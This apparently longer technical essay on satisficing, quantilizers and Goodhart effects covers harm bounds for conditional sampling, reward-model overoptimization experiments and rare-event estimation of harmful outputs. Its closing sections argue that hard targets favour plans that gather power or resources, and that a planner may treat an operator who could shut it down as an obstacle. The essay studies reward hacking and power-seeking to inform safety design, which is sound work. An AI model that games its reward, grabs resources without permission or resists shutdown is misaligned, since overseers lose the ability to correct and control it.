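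Which method did better depended on how the scoring penalized errors. Wu and Hilton's main score gives a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits estimates of a disaster rate, and under this kind of score the recombination method beat Parulekar and Liu's. When errors in both directions counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. Estimates of a target's success rate should be penalized more heavily for being too high, so the recombination method would not be the cautious choice there.

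In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often chat models give a harmful answer to a fixed request. A whole answer is closer to a plan than a single token is. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model would give them. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They checked the method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to test estimates much below one in 10,000.

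They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. If success rates are this sensitive, an estimate made with one wording of a task may not hold for another.

In autumn 2026, researchers were still looking for ways to guide the search. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that ordinary runs produce only one success per 1/p attempts, so training a model to recognize promising attempts is itself a rare-event problem. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid that training in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and use its internal representations to identify promising partial answers, then shift their budget toward those.

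For longer tasks, evaluators often divide the work into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one, and combine the results. Multiplying the success rates assumes that the milestones are independent. If one hidden factor decides them all, an agent that passes the first always passes the rest, so the chance of passing them all equals the chance of passing one, and the product is too low. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chance of finishing also depends on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, and the agent gets 100 attempts in total. Its probability of finishing is about one in ten billion if every failure sends it back to the start, and about four in a million if it keeps its progress.

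In one of their examples, an agent has failed ten times at each of four milestones. If each failure erases all progress, this record implies with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent's chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1 percent. If failures erase no progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. A claim that a target has a one-in-a-million success rate therefore needs to specify what counts as one draw.

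### Why harm can grow at most 1/p-fold

Conditional sampling picks an action that passes with probability c(a) = b(a)/p, where b(a) is its base probability, and never picks one that fails. So for every action,

c(a) ≤ b(a)/p

Now let h(a) be the harm that action a does, on any scale that starts at zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) preserves the inequality, because h(a) is never negative:

c(a)·h(a) ≤ b(a)·h(a)/p

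Adding this up over all actions gives the expected harm on each side:

expected harm under conditional sampling ≤ (1/p) × expected harm under the base distribution

The argument works for every h, so nobody has to know what the harm is or how to measure it. The same steps give a limit of 1/q for a quantilizer. In MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, sampling from the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1 percent at most 100 times as much. Best-of-N has a limit of N, because it can only pick an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing action a at least once in N tries is at most N times b(a). These limits apply to a single selection, and they multiply when a system selects several times in a row.

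Taylor also proved a converse. Suppose a designer requires that expected harm never exceed K times that of the base distribution, whatever form the harm takes. A single action might do all the harm, and to stay within the limit in that case, the system must not choose that action more than K times as often as the base distribution does. Since any action could be the harmful one, the same cap applies to all of them. The system then maximizes its expected score by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/K.

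Under a cap of K, all the actions that pass a fixed target can together receive a probability of at most K × p. A system that is certain to reach the target therefore needs K to be at least 1/p, however it chooses among the passing actions. If the designer allows only K = 100, the chance of reaching 95 is at most 0.034 percent. Without raising K, the designer can only accept failure, lower the target, or find a base distribution in which success is more common.

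If one process in a million is disastrous, the limit on the chance of disaster is about 6 in a million for a target of 60, 0.07 percent for 80, and 29 percent for 95. At a target of about 97.5 on the normal curve, success is as rare as disaster, and the limit reaches 100 percent.

The chemist also needs evidence for the one-in-a-million figure. If she tests n ordinary processes and none is disastrous, the disaster rate is below about 3/n, which makes the ceiling 3/(n × p). Since n × p is the number of successes she can expect among those processes, a ceiling of 1 percent requires enough tests to include about 300 successes, or 88 million tests for a target of 95. She could get the same ceiling by examining 300 successful processes directly and finding no disasters. Calculating the ceiling from the base distribution therefore saves work only if she has another reason to trust that distribution,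 such as a long record of people doing the job without disasters.

### When the risk stays below the ceiling

The limit describes the worst case, in which every disastrous action passes. In general, if disasters make up a share d of the base distribution and a fraction r of them reach the target, the chance that a sampled success is a disaster is

d × r / p

If harm has nothing to do with yield, disastrous processes pass as often as any others. Then r equals p, and the risk remains one in a million at every target. Between this case and the ceiling lies a case where disastrous processes are no better on average but more variable, with the same mean yield of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10. The risks, in disasters per million sampled successes, are:

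| Target | Harm unrelated to yield | Disastrous processes more variable | All disastrous processes pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 80 | 1 | 17 | 741 |
| 95 | 1 | 397 | 294,000 |

So a hard target is dangerous only where harmful actions pass more often than harmless ones. It can even make things safer if dangerous processes tend to destroy their own product, because few of them will then have high yields, and raising the target will remove them faster than the rest. But a process that damages the measuring instrument so that it always reads 100 passes at any target and comes close to the ceiling.

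The middle column shows that the risk can grow even if disastrous processes rarely pass. At a target of 95, only about one in 740 of them does, but that is still 400 times the rate for processes in general. This is a more realistic concern than the ceiling itself, because unconventional methods may well have more variable results than established ones.

### Assumptions behind the limit

The limit on harm depends on the system actually sampling from the base distribution. If it picks an action that the base distribution never produces, the ratio between the two probabilities is infinite and the limit no longer holds. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, notes that this affects many methods that combine imitation with optimization. With a continuous range of actions, each exact action has probability zero, so any method that settles on the single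 action with the best combined score has no guarantee. The chemist loses the limit in the same way if she stops drawing at random and starts improving her best process step by step. Real systems also have only a sample of human actions to learn from, and Carey warns that errors in copying the base distribution can weaken the guarantee.

The proof also assumes that h(a) is never negative, which means that actions have hidden costs but no hidden benefits. Carey examines what happens without this assumption. He writes the true value of an action as its proxy score plus a hidden part, which can be good or bad, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over the demonstrations that make up the base distribution. If no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least

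average proxy score − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

and no other strategy can guarantee more, if the designer chooses the best q. With c = 0 this is Taylor's result. The last term matters a great deal when q is small. Suppose the hidden part averages exactly zero (k = 0), but c is 1. With q = 0.00135, which corresponds to a target of 80, the guarantee falls by about 740. That loss can really occur. If 99.865 percent of ordinary processes have a hidden benefit of 1 and the remaining 0.135 percent do harm of 740, the average is zero. If the harmful processes are exactly the ones that reach 80, every success does harm of 740.

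Carey's second case reverses the assumption by capping the hidden cost of any action while leaving hidden benefits unlimited. The best guarantee then comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the demonstrations, rather than from quantilizing, which is a compromise between them. If hidden costs can't exceed the value of 20 points of yield, a maximizer that finds a process measuring 98.6 is guaranteed at least 78.6. A conditional sampler with a target of 80 averages about 82.8, so it is guaranteed only about 62.8. Simple imitation guarantees 50 − k. A chemist who works behind a blast shield, and whose worst outcome is a ruined batch, may have little reason to satisfice.

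If hidden effects can be unlimited in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrators guarantees a limit on harm. Any other strategy chooses some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. The action chosen more often could do enormous hidden harm, and the one chosen less often could have an enormous hidden benefit. These effects would balance out in the demonstrations but not in the new strategy, so even the mild target of 60 puts no limit on harm.

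MIRI reports Taylor's related finding that quantilizers, which she proposed, do badly when the "ordinary" actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected value. Everyday decisions may have large, unforeseen long-term effects, and people may do acceptably on average only because the good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do hidden good of 1,000 and half do hidden harm of 1,000. The average effect is zero, but the proof uses only the harm, which averages 500. For a target of 80, the limit on expected harm is then about 370,000, which is useless because no action can do more than 1,000 in harm.

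Selection may not cause such harm. If the hidden effects are unrelated to the score, they still cancel out among the successes. How serious the worry is depends on the job. The effects of a process in a sealed laboratory mostly stay there, so a chemist can plausibly list the serious harms and show that they are rare. This is much harder for a system that runs a company or advises a government, where ordinary decisions already affect millions of people in ways nobody has measured.

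## Checking what else would pass the test

Some actions reach a target because they are good, and others because the test overrates them. Raising the target removes some of each, but rarely in equal proportion. If it removes a larger share of the good actions than of the overrated ones, the chemist can end up with a worse process at a target of 95 than at 80, even if nothing in her pool is dangerous.

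### When faults outnumber successes

With ordinary measurement error alone, a higher target still gets her a better process on average. Since true differences make up 80 percent of the variance, a process that measures 10 points above the mean is on average 8 points above it in true yield. The processes that reach a target of 60 have an average true yield of about 62, those that reach 80 average 76, and those that reach 95 average 88. These averages are lower than the average readings, which for the processes that reach 95 is 97.

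Now suppose that one process in 100,000 gives a faulty reading. Perhaps its product stains the sensor, which then shows more than 95 whatever the true yield is. These processes are otherwise ordinary, with an average true yield of 50.

| Target | Faulty share of what passes | Mean true yield without faults | Mean true yield with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.006% | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| 80 | 0.7% | 76.3 | 76.1 |
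| 86 | 6% | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| 90 | 24% | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| 95 | 75% | 87.6 | 59.5 |

The hardest target now gives the worst result. A pool of one million contains about ten faulty processes, and all ten pass at every target. At a target of 60, 159,000 correctly measured processes also pass, but at 95 only about three do. If f is the rate of faults and p is the rate at which correctly measured processes pass, faults make up f/(f + p) of the processes that pass. Raising the target increases this fraction because it lowers p without changing f.

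The best target in this example is about 86. Raising a target improves the average true yield only while the processes it newly excludes are worse on average than the ones it keeps. Processes that measure 86 have an average true yield of about 79, the same as the average for everything that passes at that target. A higher target would exclude processes that are better on average than those that remain, even though faults make up only 6 percent of what passes at 86.

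A trial run at an easier target would give her little warning. At a target of 60, about one passing process in 16,000 is faulty, and at 80 about one in 136. If she carefully rechecks 100 processes that reached 80, she has a 48 percent chance of finding no faults. She might then raise the target to 95 with some confidence, but three quarters of the processes that pass would be faulty. The correlation between measured and true yield would not reveal the problem either. It is 0.894 without the faults, and including them changes only the fourth decimal place.

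She could notice that success comes too soon, because something now reaches 95 after about 75,000 draws on average instead of the 294,000 predicted by the normal curve. But she would find this suspicious only if she knew the prediction. If she simply counts passes, she will overestimate her success rate fourfold. Measuring again helps if the faults strike at random, but if the product stains the sensor, the same sensor will give the same wrong reading.

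The arithmetic is the same for a target like "cure this disease". Suppose one candidate drug in 10,000 works, and a trial passes 90 percent of the drugs that work and 1 percent of those that don't. Out of 10,000 candidates, the trial passes an average of 0.9 drugs that work and about 100 that don't, so fewer than one in 100 of the drugs that pass is a cure. If the same trial were used for a milder complaint that one drug in ten relieves, 91 percent of the drugs that pass would work. These figures also assume that candidates are drawn at random, and an agent that deliberately looks for faults in the trial could find them much more often.

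### Light and heavy tails

The stained sensor is a crude case of a more general pattern. Whether a high target selects large true values or large errors depends on which become rare more quickly. In the original example, an error of 45 points is ten standard deviations from the mean and would have a probability of less than one in 10^23 under a normal distribution, but the faults produce errors of that size once in 100,000 draws.

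In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, values become much rarer with each step away from the mean. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) points out that fewer than 1 percent of the normal values beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so huge values are not much rarer than large ones. Financial returns are a standard example.

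An action with true value v passes a target t if its error is at least t − v. Among the actions that pass, each true value therefore has a weight of

b(v) × P(error ≥ t − v)

where b(v) is its probability in the base distribution. Take two actions with true values of 1 and 0 and a target of 10. The better action needs an error of 9 and the worse one an error of 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller error is about 15,000 times as likely, so selection strongly favours the better action. If the probability of an error larger than x falls off as 1/x³, the smaller error is only 1.37 times as likely. At a target of 100 that ratio drops to 1.03, and the fact that an action passed is almost no evidence that it is good.

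*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two limit results for errors that are independent of the true value. If the errors have heavy tails (in a slightly stricter sense) and the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of what passes falls back to the base average as the target rises. If the tail of the errors falls faster than any exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of what passes rises without limit as the target rises. According to a footnote, this setting could model a satisficer that takes random acceptable actions, which is what conditional sampling does.

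The theorem also covers the opposite case, where true values have the heavier tail. A very high score is then nearly always due to a very good action, so an ambitious target is a very good way to find one. A chemist who hopes for a rare breakthrough therefore has to ask whether breakthroughs are more common than equally large errors in her measurements.

The average usually rises before it falls back. In Thomas and Kwa's worked example, a little selection improves the true value, and stronger selection then removes the improvement. They call the end state catastrophic because it is as bad as no selection. A reader objected that this "isn't very bad; it's where we started from!" The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill when it learns another, and that the starting point may be bad if the base distribution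 comes from a very capable system that nobody has made safe. In either case, someone who sets a target is worse off, because they have spent effort on a long search and mistakenly believe it succeeded.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several combinations of tails. They drew the true value uniformly between 0 and 1 and added an independent error to get the score. With exponential errors, the average true value rises as selection gets stricter and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor hurts. With power-law errors, which have heavier tails, it rises, drops sharply and returns to the average of an unselected action. In their plotted example, this happens even though the correlation between the score and the true value is about 0.99999.

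Based on the power-law case, they warn that with a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 percent for 0.99, and selecting the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule would have the chemist keep the top half of her pool, and all three of her targets are stricter than that. Yet without faults her results improve at every target, and with faults the best target still admits only about one process in 6,300. The rule is too strict for her because her large errors are so rare. A designer must therefore know a lot about the tail of the errors before she can rely on a high correlation.

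### What experiments with reward models found

The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers often train a reward model to score answers by how much people would prefer them, then select or train for answers with high scores. Checking this proxy against people's judgement at every level of selection would take a great many human ratings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher. The researchers generated 100,000 such comparisons, used them to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized answers for the proxy score. Since they could compute the gold score of any answer, they could see the proxy score diverge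 from the gold score it was meant to predict.

The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (in natural units) between the optimized and the original model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For example, if the gold score peaked at the best of 19 draws, the whole gain would be gone at the best of about 8,100. With reinforcement learning, the decline is slower, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

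Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 8.5 bits), then tested it up to N = 60,000 (about 14.4 bits). The chemist's targets of 80 and 95 take 9.5 and 18.2 bits, so ambitious targets can easily require selection in the range they tested. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved the gold score less, and the score peaked at almost the same divergence as with a smaller model.

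These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape in methods that train a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

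Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score rises by a fixed fraction of every increase in the proxy (0.8 for the chemist). Heavy-tailed errors could explain the fall, so Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but one of the random-token distributions was ambiguous.

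They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would write it with a probability of only about e^−1340, equivalent to about 1,900 bits of selection. If the scores were heavy-tailed, that much selection would have produced a much larger gain.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for anyone with a hard target. A sample of 16,000 would have an 85 percent chance of missing all the faults that ruin the chemist's target of 95. The researchers also measured the distribution of scores, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. They conclude that the errors in Gao's experiments probably depended on the true value. They allow, however, that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails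 in the open ones too.

A bounded score prevents some of these problems for a maximizer, because no single error can then outweigh everything else. It doesn't help a satisficer, because the same actions pass as long as the designer sets the cap at or above the target.

### When errors depend on the true value

Critics of this work most often attack its independence assumption. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post argued that a proxy usually fails because it is used outside the domain where it was a good measure. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with many more lifelike dummies than people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally a decent guide to its quality, unless the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Such errors don't behave like random noise added to the true value.

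Kwa and Thomas agree that independence is a strong assumption, and they found a case where the good result for light tails fails without it. True values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent of the true values, the average true value of the actions that pass rises without limit as the target rises. But suppose the error is removed for every action with a true value above 1 or below −1. The measurement is now more accurate for the best actions and no worse for the rest, yet nearly everything that passes a high target is a mediocre action with a large error. The average true value can't rise past 1, however high the target.

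The excellent actions had been passing with the help of errors in their favour. Without those errors, they pass only if their true value reaches the target, and mediocre actions with lucky readings pass more often. This could happen in the chemist's laboratory if the best processes run cleanly and are easy to measure, while messy processes give erratic readings.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence. If true value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value at a high target t grows in proportion to

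(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × t

With a = 80, b = 20 and c = 0, this gives the chemist's factor of 0.8. Selection keeps improving the true value as long as the true value varies more than the error. If the errors vary more and tend to be largest for the worst actions, a + c can be negative. With a = 20, b = 80 and c = −30, the factor is −0.25, so even with normal curves, each extra point on the target lowers the average true value by a quarter of a point.

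Their other case has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger when the true value is smaller. The average true value then falls to its minimum, below what an unselected action would achieve. Surprisingly, within this family it reaches that minimum faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because of how the errors and true values are linked, so a designer who checks only the tails could draw the wrong conclusion.

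El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but their tails are heavier for worse actions, which the mean and variance don't reveal. As the target rises, the actions that pass are increasingly those with the heaviest-tailed errors, and their average true value falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a more concrete example, a toy recommendation system that learns a user's taste from feedback. The test used to choose the system underestimates how much the recommendations change the user's taste. Across a wide range of possible systems, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. Of 100,000 randomly drawn systems, the best had a true score of 56,539, while the one with the highest test score had a true score of 986. They don't offer this as evidence about real recommenders, but the mechanism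 is plausible wherever a system changes the conditions it was tested under.

### How hard one can select against a flawed score

One limit holds for errors of any shape, dependent or not. If the errors average zero over the base distribution and have a standard deviation of s, then their average among the actions that pass is at most

s × √((1 − p)/p)

At a target of 60, the limit is about 10 points for the chemist. Passing processes measure 65 on average, so their average true yield is at least 55, which is better than the 50 of an unselected process. The limit rises to about 120 points at a target of 80 and about 2,400 at 95, so it guarantees nothing at either target. A later commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post cites a 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw with a bound of this type, and adds that it will probably be useful only when the base distribution is already capable, which here means that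 success is already fairly common.

How much selection a reward model can support also depends on how much data it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the true values of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain in true value over an unselected answer is then at most about

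σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

Here K is the divergence from the original model in natural units, and M is the number of comparisons in the training data relevant to the request. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't support a choice better than the best of about 2M. Doubling the gain the data can support requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

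For conditional sampling, K equals log(1/p). In this model, raising the target stops helping once 1/p exceeds roughly the number of relevant comparisons, so a one-in-294,000 answer requires at least hundreds of thousands of comparisons. To prove that such gains are achievable, Aouad and colleagues use a procedure that compares every pair in a set, which means about 43 billion comparisons for 294,000 answers.

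They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. As in Gao's experiments, the gold model was used in place of people. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the gain, so a developer who goes beyond the supported level may end up with a worse result, not just no further gain.

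Other recent work concerns selection at inference time, when a finished model generates several answers and a reward model picks one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that for any N there are cases in which the answer chosen by best-of-N falls short of the best possible policy by at least

(1 − e^−3) × √(N × ε²/32)

where ε² is the average squared error of the reward model. Drawing four times as many candidates doubles this shortfall. The proof relies on an answer with a base probability of at least 3/N, which best-of-N has at least a 95 percent chance of including among its candidates. Like the chemist's faults, a large error on such a rare answer barely affects the average error, but the selection rule is very likely to run into it.

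*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that for a broad class of these methods, including best-of-N, true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. That must depend on the kind of error, since the true value never falls when the noise is independent and normal. The paper proposes hedging, or selecting less strongly than one could, and offers an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the best setting. But finding the peak requires some information about the true reward, which is scarce at the high scores an ambitious target demands.

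Soft best-of-N is one way to select less strongly. It draws N candidates and picks one at random, with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), so β = 0 ignores the scores and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that this smoothing reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor. They rescale the scores so that answers from the original model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and show that the divergence is at most

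log(N / (1 + (N − 1) × e^−β))

With 1,000 candidates, setting β to 5 lowers this limit from 10 bits to 7. If one candidate has a faulty top score, ordinary best-of-N always picks it, while the soft version picks it about 0.5 percent of the time. The soft version gets this protection by usually missing the hard target too. Its choice is at the 81st percentile on average, and it lands in the top 0.135 percent, where the chemist's target of 80 lies, less than 1 percent of the time.

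### When every high score is costly

When resources are limited, high scores can go with bad outcomes even without measurement error. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines an earlier model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which value depends on several features of the world and the proxy includes only some of them. As in Stuart Russell's remark about neglected variables, maximizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature to an extreme. Here that extreme is the feature's lowest possible level, because any resources spent on it could raise the proxy instead.

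In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness. If we replace Neth's maximizer with a satisficer, a happiness target of 3.5 allows up to 3.1 of beauty, a target of 4 allows 2, and a target of 4.2 allows only 0.7. The highest possible total value drops from 6.6 to 6.0 and then to 4.9. The satisficer may not achieve that total, since it isn't instructed to use the remaining resources on beauty.

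Neth also shows that the damage in this model is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. If a world starts with 3 of each feature, maximizing happiness reduces the total from 6 to about 4.25. But if it starts with 2 of each, the total rises slightly from 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem guarantees a severe loss only if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

The trade-off is complete if every action that passes the test causes harm. Suppose every process in the chemist's pool that measures 80 or more uses a solvent that leaves a toxic residue, and no other process uses it. She will get a toxic process whether she takes the first success, samples at random from all the successes or picks the one with the highest yield. Choosing at random among acceptable actions protects her only if some of them are harmless. Here none are, and the harm reaches the 1/p limit.

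A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick a toxic process only 1.35 percent of the time, because most of the top tenth scores below 80. At q = 0.001 it would pick a toxic process every time. Stopping early therefore helps only if the search stops below 80, which is less than the yield the chemist asked for. If she needs 80, she has to change the pool or penalize residue in the score. Before starting a long search, she can ask whether anyone can describe a process that would reach 80 and leave no residue.

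## Predicting how a planning agent would reach a hard target

If every process that reaches a yield of 80 leaves a toxic residue, the chemist will get the residue whichever one they pick. Plans can have the same problem. Suppose nearly every plan that would cure a certain disease begins by acquiring a lot of money, computing power or influence. A system that finds a working plan will then probably find one that begins that way, even if power is not one of its goals and it would stop as soon as it had the cure.

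A more familiar argument about AI and power starts from the system's objectives. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have an incentive to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. A satisficer seems less exposed to this argument because it gains nothing from power beyond what its target requires, though an ambitious target may require a great deal of power.

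### The argument from plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued along these lines in a series of online conversations in late 2021. He had extremely ambitious targets in mind because he believed someone would have to use advanced AI to stop others from building AI that destroys the world. He and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discussed whether an AI could help by doing research on AI safety. Ngo thought this less dangerous because it means solving intellectual problems, not achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world. He said an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about subjects in which it could then easily find harmful strategies.

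He described such problems as searches for an input to the world whose result gets a high score. He also thought that the ability to search well carries over from one outcome to another, much as a system that learns to drive red cars inevitably learns to drive blue ones.

Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, such as a hypothetical case where a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, would be enough to save the world. He thought a system might find such a proof by memorizing a vast number of shallow proof patterns and searching widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He did not expect the same approach to solve AI safety.

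In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the reasoning as follows. A plan with a large effect on the world will soon go wrong unless the planner forecasts events, anticipates obstacles and finds ways around them. Having people carry out the AI's plan would help only a little, because a plan for the wrong goal can still be disastrous if the people following it don't understand it.

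Yudkowsky thought it would not help much. He argued that the plans would either be powerful enough to matter when humans carried them out, or so weak that the AI would be no more useful than a rock. He imagined a plan for building molecular machines that consisted of megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, and said no human could check it. He also asked people not to call any of these replies his main argument, since he had tailored them to the questions.

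People can be obstacles to a plan. Yudkowsky recalled Nate Soares's example of getting a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. A planner good at this will also see a reason to prevent people from filling the room with fog. For the same reason, a planner with a hard target may treat an operator who could shut it down as another obstacle.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an online essay by Veedrac, applies the idea to a system that hardly seems to be an agent. In its scenario, the reader has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human, has deliberately limited its abilities, and believes it can't do unlimited harm. As the title suggests, Veedrac thinks the danger lies in highly optimized results and treats agents as the means by which those results do damage. One commenter objects that claims such as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power"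 are false on any reasonable definition of the two terms.

Conditional sampling shows what to do in each position, and it can select very strongly without having goals. But when successes are too rare to find by sampling at random, a faster search has to forecast the results of its plans, compare them and revise the plans, which is much of what people mean by agency.

### A calculation with resource-gathering plans

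Suppose 1 percent of the plans in the base distribution first gather large extra resources, and the system picks at random from the plans that succeed. On an easy task, resource-gathering plans succeed 90 percent of the time and other plans 50 percent. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 gather resources and 90 of those succeed, while 4,950 of the other 9,900 succeed. The system therefore has a 90 in 5,040 chance of picking a resource-gathering plan, or about 1.8 percent.

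Suppose that on a hard task, plans that gather resources succeed 1 percent of the time and other plans succeed one time in a million. If 1 million out of 100 million plans gather resources, 10,000 of those succeed, compared with 99 of the other 99 million. About 99 percent of the successful plans therefore gather resources.

| Task | Success rate with extra resources | Success rate without | Share of successful plans that gather resources |
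|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Hard, resources help far more | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Hard, resources help as much as on the easy task | 0.00018% | 0.0001% | 1.8% |

The system follows the same rule on both tasks and has no preference for resources on either. The hard task is not especially extreme. About one plan in 9,900 succeeds, so finding one takes 13.3 bits of selection, which is between the amounts needed for the chemist's targets of 80 and 95.

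A system that maximizes its probability of success would gather resources even on the easy task, because a 90 percent chance of success is better than a 50 percent chance. A satisficer that samples from the successes avoids gathering resources on the easy task, so it is much milder than the maximizer there. On the hard task, it avoids gathering resources only 1 percent of the time.

The last row of the table shows that difficulty alone doesn't produce this result. What matters is the ratio between the two success rates:

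odds among successful plans = odds in the base distribution × (success rate with resources / success rate without)

In the base distribution, the odds that a plan gathers resources are 1 to 99. Resource-gathering plans succeed 1.8 times as often as other plans on the easy task and 10,000 times as often on the hard one. They make up half of the successes once this ratio reaches 99. If the ratio stays at 1.8, their share stays at 1.8 percent however rare success becomes, and if resources don't help at all, it stays at 1 percent. The argument from plans therefore depends on the empirical claim that extra resources help much more with hard tasks than with easy ones.

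Gathering resources also need not be harmful, since a plan can do it by applying for a grant and hiring more staff. Suppose that one resource-gathering plan in 100 takes what it needs without permission, and that these plans succeed as often as the other resource-gathering ones. They then make up about 0.018 percent of the successful plans on the easy task and 1 percent on the hard one. That is a 55-fold increase, but 99 percent of the successful plans on the hard task still don't take resources without permission.

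### How much extra resources help

The chemist can work out the ratio for her own search. Suppose most plans test 1,000 processes, but 1 percent first acquire enough equipment to test a million.

| Target (measured yield) | Success with 1,000 tests | Success with a million tests | Ratio | Share of successful plans that acquire the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 | 1% |
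| 80 | 74% | almost 100% | 1.35 | 1.3% |
| 95 | 0.34% | 97% | 285 | 74% |

For even harder targets, the ratio would keep rising toward 1,000 but could not exceed it, because a thousand times as many tests make success at most a thousand times as likely. The share would therefore level off at 91 percent, or at about 9 percent if the equipment allowed only ten times as many tests. In a search of this kind, the amount of extra resources available limits how much a hard target can favour plans that acquire them.

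Long projects have no such limit. Suppose a project must get past a series of obstacles to succeed, and a plan has a 90 percent chance of getting past each one with extra resources and a 50 percent chance without them. Each obstacle multiplies the ratio by 1.8. Resource-gathering plans make up 1.8 percent of the successes with one obstacle, 16 percent with five, 78 percent with ten and more than 99.9 percent with 20. A modest advantage at each obstacle is therefore enough for these plans to make up most of the successes, as long as there are many obstacles and the resources help with most of them.

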